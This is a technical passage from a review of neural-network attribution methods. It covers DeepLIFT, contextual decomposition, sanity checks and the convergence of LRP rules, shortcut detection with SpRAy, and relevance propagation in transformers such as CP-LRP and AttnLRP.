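In a related finding from 2020, Sixt and two colleagues reported that z+ heatmaps hardly depend on a network's later layers. LRP developers Arras, Osman and Samek responded that the z+ rule picked out the right objects in a network that answers questions about images, and suggested that the problem might dominate only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained a network of the same type and compared 1,000 heatmaps. Asking a different question moved the highlighted area, but explaining a different answer to the same question made no visible difference. They attribute the movement to the network's training, which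 aligns its image features with its representation of the question. Montavon, Samek and Müller, also LRP developers, had warned in 2018 that relevance can lose its connection to the predicted concept when it passes through many fully connected layers.

The Taylor argument is therefore a sound way to derive rules for one neuron, but it does not guarantee that applying these rules layer by layer explains a deep network correctly.

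### DeepLIFT: differences from a reference

Deep Taylor decomposition runs into linear regions because it uses the slope at one point to describe the change between two. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, avoid this by using the change itself. Their method is DeepLIFT, which, as described above, compares every activation with its value at a reference input x⁰. The user chooses the reference, and the scores C_i must add up to the difference in the output:

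Σ_i C_i = f(x) − f(x⁰)

DeepLIFT passes *multipliers* backwards, where a multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that caused it. For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. For an activation function that turns a sum z into an activation a, the standard "Rescale" rule uses

m = (a − a⁰) / (z − z⁰)

The multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do in the chain rule. When z is very close to z⁰, the method uses the ordinary derivative to avoid dividing by almost zero.

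This solves the saturation problem. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, gradient × input gives a score of zero. Moving from a reference of x = 0 to x = 2 lowers the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is 1/2. The two minus signs cancel, and x receives 2 · 1/2 = 1, the full change in the output. The method also helps where leave-one-out scores fail. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) equals 1 at (1, 1), and setting either input to zero leaves it at 1, so both leave-one-out scores are zero. DeepLIFT gives each input 0.5.

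DeepLIFT matches the basic LRP rule when every reference activation is zero, because the multiplier then becomes a/z, the ratio that LRP uses. This happens with an all-zero reference, no biases, and an activation function that returns zero at zero, such as ReLU or tanh. In ReLU networks with biases, the two methods still give the same input scores for an all-zero reference if each neuron is either active at both the input and the reference or inactive at both. That is why the small network with a bias of +1 on h1 gave scores of 6 and −3 under both methods. With a bias of −1, h1 is inactive at the reference and its sum rises from −1 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. DeepLIFT then gives 3.33 and −2.33, which sum to the output of 1, whereas the basic rule still gives 6 and −3.

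The Rescale rule can still give a score of zero to an input that matters. For example, the minimum of two numbers can be written as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (3, 1), with a reference of zero, the rule gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1. Shrikumar and colleagues introduced a second rule, RevealCancel, that treats positive and negative contributions separately. It is meant to approximate Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. In this example, each input has a Shapley value of 0.5.

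All of these scores depend on the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues used a black image for handwritten digits, since black is the background. For DNA they used either the typical frequencies of the four letters or an average over shuffled copies of the sequence. Koenen and Wright describe DeepSHAP, a later extension that averages DeepLIFT scores over many references. The averaged scores explain how the output differs from the average output over those references. The reference plays much the same role as a root point, but a single reference serves the whole network, and the user has to state it explicitly.

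### Contextual decomposition: splitting activations on the way forward

The methods so far start at the output and score all the inputs at once. Contextual decomposition starts at the input and follows one chosen group of inputs forward. Murdoch and colleagues introduced it in *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) for long short-term memory networks, which read a sentence word by word. The user picks a word or phrase, and the method splits every hidden state h into two parts:

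h = β + γ

β is the part due to the chosen words, and γ is everything else. The final layer multiplies the last state by its weights W, so the phrase's contribution to the class scores is W·β.

A weighted sum splits cleanly, but an activation function does not. The method averages the effect of adding β before γ and after it. For tanh, the share of β is

½ · [tanh(β) + tanh(β + γ) − tanh(γ)]

If β = 2 and γ = −1, the shares are about 1.24 and −0.48, which add up to tanh(1) = 0.76. These networks also multiply activations by gates, and each product mixes the two parts. In (2 + 1)·(3 + 1) = 12, the first number in each bracket belongs to the phrase. The product 2·3 = 6 is assigned to the phrase, and the other 6 to the remainder. The remainder therefore includes every interaction between the phrase and the rest of the sentence.

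This makes it possible to score "not good" as a unit and compare the result with the scores for "not" and "good". *Beyond Word Importance* reports that on two sentiment datasets the method picked out phrases whose sentiment differed from their surroundings, and that its scores for single words compared favourably with those of earlier methods. However, the scores for separate words do not add up to the output, because neither word's score includes their interaction. Every new phrase also needs another forward pass. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on the method, cautions that the split is an approximation. Words interact nonlinearly, so β cannot give the exact effect of a phrase on the prediction.

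### Relevance as a flow

In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, proposed a different foundation for LRP. They replace the local Taylor expansions with a single optimisation problem. Relevance becomes a flow along the network's connections, and conservation at every hidden neuron becomes a constraint, as with current in an electrical circuit. Many flows satisfy this. To choose among them, the user specifies a *reference*, a number ρ_ij for each connection taken from the forward pass. Dividing by the total at each neuron turns the reference into proportions:

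K_ij = ρ_ij / Σ_k ρ_kj

The solution is the conserving flow whose proportions differ least from K in relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that this flow is unique and sends K_ij·R_j from neuron j to neuron i. Using the contribution a_i·w_ij as the reference gives the basic rule. Keeping only the positive contributions gives the z+ rule, and weighting the positive and negative ones separately gives the αβ rule. References with negative entries need an extended definition of relative entropy and a constraint on signs.

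The relative entropy is always zero at the solution, because a conserving flow can match the chosen proportions exactly. The optimisation therefore returns the proportions the user put in. Gibaru and Nyiri state that their theorem neither singles out a reference nor guarantees a faithful explanation. The user has to choose the reference, just as deep Taylor decomposition requires choosing a root point, but here no linear region restricts the choice.

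The formulation restores conservation to the αβ rule at neurons with only positive or only negative contributions, by dividing all of the neuron's relevance among the contributions it has. In the small network without biases, with α = 2 and β = 1, the scores change from (8, −8) to (10, −7), which add up to the output of 3. Gibaru and Nyiri also let α and β vary between neurons, so that a more active neuron sends more of its relevance to its positive contributions.

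They also derive a new rule by comparing the flow with the reference on each connection instead of comparing proportions. They call it Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, after the iterative algorithm that computes it. Unlike LRP, it takes account of the lower layers when dividing relevance higher up. Awkwardly, its scores can change when a hidden neuron's activation is multiplied by 9 and its outgoing weights are divided by 9, even though the network still computes the same function. In their example, the flow through that neuron rises from 3.33 to 4.29 out of 5, while the z+ rule assigns it 4 in both cases.

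Gibaru and Nyiri compared the rules on VGG-16. To measure faithfulness, they blurred patches of 200 photographs in order of relevance, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest, and calculated the area between the two curves. They also measured how much of the relevance fell on the animal in 200 photographs of cats and dogs.

| Rule | Output left to biases | Faithfulness | Share of relevance on the animal | Seconds per image |
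|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 92% | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.11 |
| z+ | 16% | 0.431 | 0.816 | 0.16 |
| Repaired αβ (α = 2, β = 1) | 32% | 0.431 | 0.855 | 0.26 |
| Activity-weighted | 10% | 0.419 | 0.785 | 0.24 |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0.329 | 0.642 | 22 |
| Sinkhorn with negative contributions | 40% | 0.427 | 0.820 | 93 |
| Random scores | – | −0.001 | 0.577 | – |

None of the new rules was more faithful than the z+ rule on this network, and the Sinkhorn versions took more than a hundred times as long. The basic rule did little better than random scores on faithfulness. It was also the least stable. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed its heatmaps by 1.5%, compared with about 0.1% or less for the z+, repaired αβ and activity-weighted rules.

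The repair mattered more on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image classifier whose hidden activations can be negative. The ordinary z+ rule lost a median of 45% of the output there, and the repaired version lost none. The activity-weighted rule had the highest faithfulness, at 0.249, compared with 0.216 for the repaired z+ rule and 0.063 for gradient × input.

Gibaru and Nyiri also compared VGG-16 heatmaps for the predicted class with heatmaps for the runner-up class. The pixel rankings were almost identical under every rule except the basic one, with a rank correlation of 1.00 to two decimal places. The correlation was 0.76 under the basic rule.

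## Tests of relevance maps: what they depend on and what they find

A relevance map can outline the right object and still reveal little about the network. If a photograph shows one dog on a plain lawn, almost any method that responds to edges will highlight the dog. Gibaru and Nyiri's heatmaps raise the same doubt because they are nearly identical for the predicted class and the runner-up. To check how much a map depends on what a network has learned, one can destroy the learned weights and see whether the map changes.

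### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the top and continuing until no trained weights remained. After each step they computed a new map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map. They also tried randomising single layers on their own, and training networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them.

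Maps of the plain gradient changed substantially, as did maps from GradCAM, which weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed. This method computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass.

In the gradient × input map of one photograph, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the rank correlation between the signed scores and those of the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because the score is the gradient multiplied by the input, and only the gradient is randomized. A black pixel with value zero scores zero whatever the gradient is, so a white digit on a black background keeps its shape. The same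 applies to the basic LRP rule, which equals gradient × input in ReLU networks.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no network, and its output looked much like some of the maps. They concluded that nobody can judge by eye whether a map depends on the model. They did not test the LRP rules that favour positive contributions.

### Why non-negative rules lose the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, did test those rules, and most of them failed. They also found a mathematical reason.

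One step of LRP is a matrix multiplication. If R is the list of relevances in one layer, the layer below receives Z·R, where column j of the matrix Z lists the shares that neuron j sends to each neuron below it. The whole backward pass is then a chain:

input relevance = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · (relevance at the output)

Under the z+ rule, every share is zero or positive, and the shares each neuron sends to the layer below add up to 1. Suppose that every layer has two neurons. The first always sends 80% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 20% to the second, while the second sends 40% to the first and 60% to the second. An explanation of class A starts with all the relevance on the first output neuron, and one of class B starts with all of it on the second.

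| Layers passed | Explaining class A | Explaining class B | Gap in first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.56, 0.44) | 0.16 |
| 5 | (0.670, 0.330) | (0.660, 0.340) | 0.01 |
| 10 | (0.6667, 0.3333) | (0.6666, 0.3334) | 0.0001 |

Each layer averages the two columns of the product matrix again, so they move closer together, and after ten layers they are almost the same. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector has rank one, and it turns any starting relevance into the same pattern. The starting values can still change the map's overall size or sign, but software usually rescales maps before displaying them. The class and the upper layers then no longer influence the explanation.

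Sixt and colleagues prove a general version for infinite products of non-negative matrices, where the matrices approach a limit. Their proof tracks the largest angle between any two columns of the product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix mixes the columns with non-negative weights, so the new columns lie between the old ones and the angle cannot grow. The angle shrinks to zero unless the limiting matrix has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles.

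The right-angle exception matters for convolutional networks. Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if the two neurons share no inputs, in which case their relevance never mixes. This applies at first to neurons that receive input from distant parts of an image. The pattern then converges within each location, but the upper layers can still make one location stronger than another. Overlap between patches gradually removes this influence.

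Real networks have a limited number of layers, but convergence is fast. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices the size of those in VGG-16, seven multiplications were enough to make the columns identical to within rounding error.

Negative shares can prevent this. Suppose the columns are (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), each of which also adds up to 1. The gap between the two explanations then doubles at every layer, and after five layers they are (16.5, −15.5) and (−15.5, 16.5). In each, large scores of opposite sign cancel to give a total of 1. Class sensitivity can therefore come with the noise that makes the basic rule hard to use in deep networks.

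### Which rules are affected

To measure convergence in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues put two random relevance vectors into a high layer, propagated both downwards and calculated the cosine similarity of the results. A similarity of 1 means both vectors produced the same pattern. They used 200 images with five random vectors each.

| Method | Result on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| z+ rule | converges, among the fastest |
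| αβ rule with α = 2, β = 1 | converges |
| αβ rule with α = 5, β = 4 | converges on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16, with noisier maps |
| Guided backpropagation | converges |
| Basic rule | does not converge |
| DeepLIFT | does not converge |

The converging methods reached a similarity of at least 0.99, except for α = 5 on VGG-16, where it was lower. Even in a six-layer network, the median for the z+ rule was above 0.999999. The proof also covers the w² and bounded-input rules, because neither produces negative shares.

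A simpler comparison divides the methods in the same way. Sixt and colleagues compared each method's maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1 and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. When they repeated the randomisation test, they also found a bug in the 2018 code that had kept guided backpropagation's maps identical when early layers were randomised, but the method's insensitivity to the later layers was not caused by the bug.

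DeepLIFT escapes because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too.

Practitioners rarely use the z+ rule throughout a network, so the result for mixed rules is more relevant to them. Sixt and colleagues tested the basic rule in the fully connected layers with the αβ rule in the convolutional ones. Randomizing the top layers of VGG-16 changed the maps, but mostly in the brightness of whole regions. The top layers could not change which details were highlighted within a region. The combination did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, which has just one fully connected layer. Its last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, so a few overlapping patches cover the whole image. Some researchers had proposed subtracting the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class, which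 increases the visible difference but does not prevent the convergence.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because standard image datasets show one kind of object per picture. They also think it may do little harm in some applications. Signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan, for instance, are local features, and the scan contains little evidence for a competing class.

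*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a different interpretation, that such maps represent the input information used in a decision and should not be treated as scores of the inputs. This may justify using the maps as pictures, but it abandons LRP's original claim that each number is a share of the output.

### Objections to the randomisation test

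Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped develop LRP, argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that many people have read too much into the randomization test. They accept that an explanation should depend on the network's weights, but deny that the method whose maps change most is the best one.

Their argument starts from a conflict between two kinds of test. They ranked the regions of 1,000 photographs by relevance, blurred the 30 highest-ranked regions and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input). In the randomisation test, the order was roughly reversed.

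Part of the explanation lies in how the test compares maps. SSIM includes the factor

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is negligible, a covariance of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.5, and a covariance of zero gives almost zero. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

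Randomising the top of a network also leaves much of its behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of upper layers can respond to it either, and a correct map will leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with their old values, so a faithful map should hardly change.

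Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights, so regions that have them tend to dominate the map whatever the weights above them are. One group of neurons might have activations at least ten times as strong as those of another group of the same size. If the stronger group makes a positive contribution to the next neuron, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weaker group at most a 3% chance of contributing more.

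The result also depends on the task. Binder and colleagues cite *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), where Yona and Greenfeld found that some methods appear to fail because of the task and not because they ignore the weights. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass. They suggest leaving out features to which the network does not respond and the part of the explanation that travels through skip connections, but concede that these corrections would have to differ between architectures. They also concede that their preferred test is imperfect, because blurred patches make an image unlike anything in the training data.

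These objections weaken the use of randomisation scores as a ranking, but they do not remove the convergence problem, because the comparison between two classes and the test with random relevance vectors both leave the trained network unchanged. The two sets of findings are also compatible. On a photograph with one main object, a map that highlights this object for every class will do well in a test that blurs the highlighted regions, and will fail only when it is used to explain why the network preferred one class to another.

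### Finding shortcuts with relevance maps

A map that shows little difference between classes may still reveal that a classifier is using the wrong part of the input. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known examples. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues.

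One test compared two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique to which LRP also applies. Both recognised horses accurately. The neural network's relevance was concentrated on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was often concentrated in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction but hardly affected the neural network's. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

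These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps, which suggested where to look. The edits changed the output, and this confirmed that the tag mattered, whether or not the relevance scores were accurate.

Since nobody can inspect thousands of maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps automatically. It builds a graph in which each map is a node and similar maps have strong links, and then looks for tightly connected groups. For the horse photographs it found four:

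- the horse and its rider
- a source tag on a portrait-format picture
- a source tag on a landscape-format picture
- hurdles and other riding equipment

SpRAy also revealed that the neural network had learned to use image padding as a shortcut for recognising aeroplanes. The researchers had padded the borders of the pictures to make them square, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

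Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested how well this works under harder conditions. They used five image datasets, each with a misleading feature: background brightness, a watermark, a person's gender, a hospital's typical colouring, and the size of an ovarian follicle. For four of the datasets they made two versions of 1,000 images each, one where the feature was misleading for one class and one where it was misleading for both. In the second version, 98% of the images in each class followed the pattern, which left eight exceptions per class for training and two for validation.

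The damage did not show up in ordinary accuracy. On the strict version of the brightness task, the network classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly. But on new images, its accuracy averaged 51.1% over the four combinations of class and brightness, and was 1.8% on the worst combination.

Most of the correction methods Delzer and Bender compared need labels showing which images contain the misleading feature, and SpRAy is one way to get them. In four of the nine settings, it gave no usable labels. These included both versions of the gender task, perhaps because gender involves many visual cues at once. Where SpRAy worked, it sometimes needed extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that anyone could have found the right parameters without already knowing the misleading feature.

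The table gives average accuracy over the four groups in the five settings with usable labels. RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network to be insensitive to the direction in a hidden layer that represents the shortcut. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) needs no group labels. It generates altered images that flip the network's prediction. An expert then judges whether the true class has changed, and CFKD retrains the network on the images whose true class is unchanged.

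| Setting | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, both classes | 51.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Brightness, one class | 68.1 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Watermark, both classes | 51.3 | 68.7 | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Hospital, one class | 75.4 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicle size | 72.5 | 79.8 | 68.8 | 83.9 |

Correction with SpRAy's labels made the follicle classifier worse than it was without correction, but on the first brightness task these imperfect labels gave a better result than the true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such swings to having only two validation images per minority group, too few to choose settings reliably.

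CFKD came first in six of the nine settings when the other methods had true labels. Bender is one of its developers, and the "expert" in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, which a practitioner would not have. SpRAy has a good record of finding simple, visible artefacts, but a much weaker one as an automatic source of labels for repairing a network.

### A system with known equations

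Nobody knows the correct attribution for a photograph. This is partly why Higgs and colleagues chose the Lorenz system, whose equations show exactly how the future state depends on the present one. Their network received the three variables x, y and z and predicted their values 0.25 time units later, explaining 99.99% of the variance in the test data.

They computed three references from the equations, without using the network. The first is the true derivative of each future variable with respect to each present one, which corresponds to the gradient. The second multiplies this derivative by the present state and is the reference for gradient × input and LRP. The third accumulates the derivative along a path from the average state, for comparison with integrated gradients and Shapley values.

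The methods fell into the same three families. Except for LRP with the z+ rule, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. Signs were less informative, since they agreed 90% to 100% of the time with matching references and 65% to 76% of the time with mismatched ones. When signs were included, LRP and gradient × input had almost no correlation with the plain gradient (−0.08 to 0.02). These methods therefore measure different things, and a disagreement between them does not mean that one is wrong.

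The ε and γ rules scored well against a reference that has the form of gradient × input. The ε rule closely approximates gradient × input in any ReLU network, so a match is better evidence about the network's derivatives than about LRP. The z+ rule scored lower partly because it calculates a different quantity. It was used in only one layer, so the test cannot show whether its maps converge.

The Lorenz system spends most of its time circling within one of two lobes, and small differences grow quickly only in the corridor between them. Higgs and colleagues found that the network's forecast errors were larger in the corridor, as expected, but the explanations matched the physics better there. Inside the lobes, the forecasts were excellent and the match was poor. Small errors hardly grow in the lobes, so a network can predict well there even if it has learned the wrong dependence on its inputs.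 A physically implausible attribution can therefore accurately describe a network that forecasts well.

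## Relevance propagation in transformers

The image classifiers in the tests above have weights that stay fixed once training ends. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many newer image classifiers, also contain attention layers, which compute some of their weights anew for each input. The earlier propagation rules do not cover these layers. Researchers have extended the rules in two main ways, and which extension performs best depends on the test.

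### What attention computes

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and an image into patches, which it treats in the same way. Each token has a vector, and attention layers pass information between these vectors. The layer multiplies every token's vector by learned weights to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. It then compares the query at position j with the key at every position i, turns the scores into attention weights with a softmax, and uses these weights to average the values:

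z_ji = q_j · k_i / √d

A_ji = exp(z_ji) / Σ_k exp(z_jk)

o_j = Σ_i A_ji·v_i

Here d is the number of entries in a key vector. A layer runs several copies of this calculation, called heads, in parallel. Transformers also contain feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and normalisation layers, which typically subtract a vector's mean and divide by its standard deviation.

Suppose one position attends to two tokens whose values are 8 and 4. If the attention scores are 1.10 and 0, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 6 + 1 = 7.

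### Why the earlier rules break down

The basic LRP rule divides relevance among activations that a layer multiplies by fixed weights. In attention, the weights and the values they multiply both depend on the input. Suppose an output has 7 units of relevance and two weighted values contribute to it in the ratio 6 to 1. Treating the attention weights as fixed gives the two values 6 and 1 units, and treating the values as fixed gives the two attention weights the same amounts. Doing both assigns 14 units of relevance when there are only 7.

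The softmax causes a different problem, because the attention weights must sum to 1. If we hide the second token, the first receives all the attention and the output rises from 7 to 8. The second token's leave-one-out score is therefore −1, although it contributes +1 to the sum. Hiding the first token lowers the output to 4, so its leave-one-out score is 3.

Gradient × input does not solve these problems. It assigns 6 and 1 to the values and 0.82 each to the first token's key and the query, for a total of 8.65. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives the general formula and shows that the surplus depends on how strongly the scores z vary together with the token vectors.

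Normalisation has the opposite effect. Doubling every entry of a vector hardly changes its normalised version, so the gradient × input scores below the layer nearly cancel. Ali and colleagues prove that

Σ R(x_i) = (1 − Var(x) / (ε + Var(x))) · Σ R(y_i)

where x is the layer's input, y is its output, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.000001, only about a millionth of the relevance passes through. In a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the sum of the gradient × input scores was almost anticorrelated with the output it should have matched.

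### CP-LRP: holding the attention weights constant

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants during the backward pass, which turns attention into an ordinary weighted sum. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation". All the relevance goes to the values:

R(v_i) = Σ_j (A_ji·v_i / Σ_k A_jk·v_k) · R(o_j)

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants, so the queries and keys receive no relevance, like the gates in long short-term memory networks. They also treat the standard deviation in each normalisation layer as a constant, which makes the layer linear. A programmer marks both as constants in the code and then computes gradient × input.

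In the example, CP-LRP assigns the two tokens relevance scores of 6 and 1. Setting each value to zero in turn, with the attention weights frozen, would give the same leave-one-out scores. CP-LRP therefore explains what each token contributed given the attention weights, but not why the weights have those values.

Ali and colleagues tested each change separately on several datasets, including SST-2, a set of short movie reviews. In one test, they started with a blank sentence and added the most relevant tokens first. In the other, they removed the least relevant tokens first and measured the squared change in the logits.

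| Changed layers | Adding tokens (higher is better) | Removing tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (gradient × input) | 0.847 | 2.10 |
| Attention only | 0.855 | 2.02 |
| Normalisation only | 0.907 | 1.78 |
| Both | 0.908 | 1.56 |

Most of the gain came from the normalisation layers. On IMDB, a set of longer reviews, changing only the attention layers gave a slightly worse result than gradient × input when adding tokens (0.911 against 0.920).

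### AttnLRP: sharing relevance between the factors

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that holding the attention weights constant makes it impossible to explain the queries and keys. Their method gives each factor of a product half of the relevance. If p numbers the entries of a value vector, the rules are

R(A_ji) = Σ_p (A_ji·v_ip / (2·o_jp)) · R(o_jp)

R(v_ip) = Σ_j (A_ji·v_ip / (2·o_jp)) · R(o_jp)

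plus a small stabilising term in each denominator. The equal split agrees with the Shapley value for a baseline of zero, because a product is zero whenever any factor is missing, so no factor deserves more credit than another.

The relevance of the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues use a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual scores, which gives

R(z_ji) = z_ji · (R(A_ji) − A_ji · Σ_k R(A_jk))

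In the example, the values now receive 3 and 0.5, and so do the attention weights. The first score receives 1.10 · (3 − 0.75 · 3.5) = 0.41, which the method splits equally between the query and the first key. The second score is zero, so it receives nothing. This leaves 3.91 of the original 7 units, and the softmax absorbs the other 3.09.

Achtibat and colleagues compare this loss to the share of relevance that a bias absorbs in an ordinary layer. A softmax of N zeros returns 1/N for each entry, so part of its output does not come from the input. Earlier adaptations of LRP made the softmax pass on all of its relevance. This can assign relevance to an input of zero, and the next step then divides by that zero. In one example with the language model LLaMa 2, two of these adaptations produced relevance values as large as 10¹⁵, while those of AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

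Despite their different rules, both methods amount to gradient × input on a rewritten network. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, show that AttnLRP's equal split follows from replacing each product a·b with ½·a·b plus a constant equal in value, which halves the gradient without changing the output. Their implementation ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

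### Deletion and insertion results

Achtibat and colleagues measured deletion fidelity by setting input parts to zero, first from most to least relevant and then from least to most relevant. They recorded the logit after each deletion and calculated the area between the two curves. An insertion test gives no independent evidence here, because adding the least relevant parts first to an empty input produces the same partly filled inputs as deleting the most relevant parts first, in reverse order.

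They also used questions from SQuAD v2, where the answer appears in an accompanying passage, and counted how often the most relevant token belonged to the correct answer. The first three columns below give areas between curves, and the last two give this accuracy.

| Method | Image classifier ViT-B-16 | LLaMa 2, IMDB | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
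| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP with γ rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP has the best or joint best result in every column, but the new attention rules explain only part of its lead. On the image classifier, AttnLRP uses the γ rule in many linear layers to reduce noise. Giving CP-LRP the same rule raised its result from 2.53 to 6.06 and closed nearly all of the gap with AttnLRP.

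On the language models, much of AttnLRP's gain over CP-LRP came from its rules for operations outside attention. LLaMa 2 and Mixtral also multiply activations in their feed-forward layers, and Mixtral uses another softmax to choose between groups of these layers. Ali and colleagues had not proposed rules for either operation, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP by treating one factor as a constant. Replacing CP-LRP's attention rules with AttnLRP's raised the LLaMa 2 result on IMDB from 1.72 to 2.09, and replacing the feed-forward rule raised it to 2.50. On Mixtral, accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.70 with the new attention rules, to 0.78 with the feed-forward rule and to 0.96 with the rule for the second softmax.

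### Implementation invariance

*Implementation invariance* requires that two networks receive the same explanation if they compute the same function, even if they compute it in different ways. Leave-one-out scores meet this requirement because they depend only on inputs and outputs. LRP scores also depend on the intermediate steps, and researchers had already found that rearranging ReLU or batch normalisation layers can change them.

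*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's equal split has the same weakness. Its example is the product x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), which equals 24. If the network first multiplies x1 by x2, the final product is 6·4, and each factor receives a relevance of 12. AttnLRP then splits the 12 for x1·x2 equally, so x1 receives 6. If the network first multiplies x2 by x3, x1 receives 12.

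| Calculation | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Setting any input to zero makes the output zero, so every leave-one-out score is 24. Achtibat and colleagues' rule for a product of N factors would give each input 8 if the software treated the multiplication as one step. The unequal scores therefore come from applying the rule to two factors at a time.

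You et al. then tested attention layers without a softmax, where the order of multiplication does not affect the result. They built two digit classifiers with the same weights, one computing (QKᵀ)V and the other Q(KᵀV), where Q, K and V are the matrices of queries, keys and values. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with the leave-one-out scores. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but these correlated at −0.37 with the leave-one-out scores, so a method can score equivalent computations identically and still not match the effect of removing inputs.

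In a standard transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications prevents this regrouping. The experiment therefore proves a defect in the rule but does not measure how much the defect affects ordinary language models. You et al. suggest treating larger parts of an attention block as a single unit, much as LRP users merge batch normalisation into a neighbouring layer.

### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

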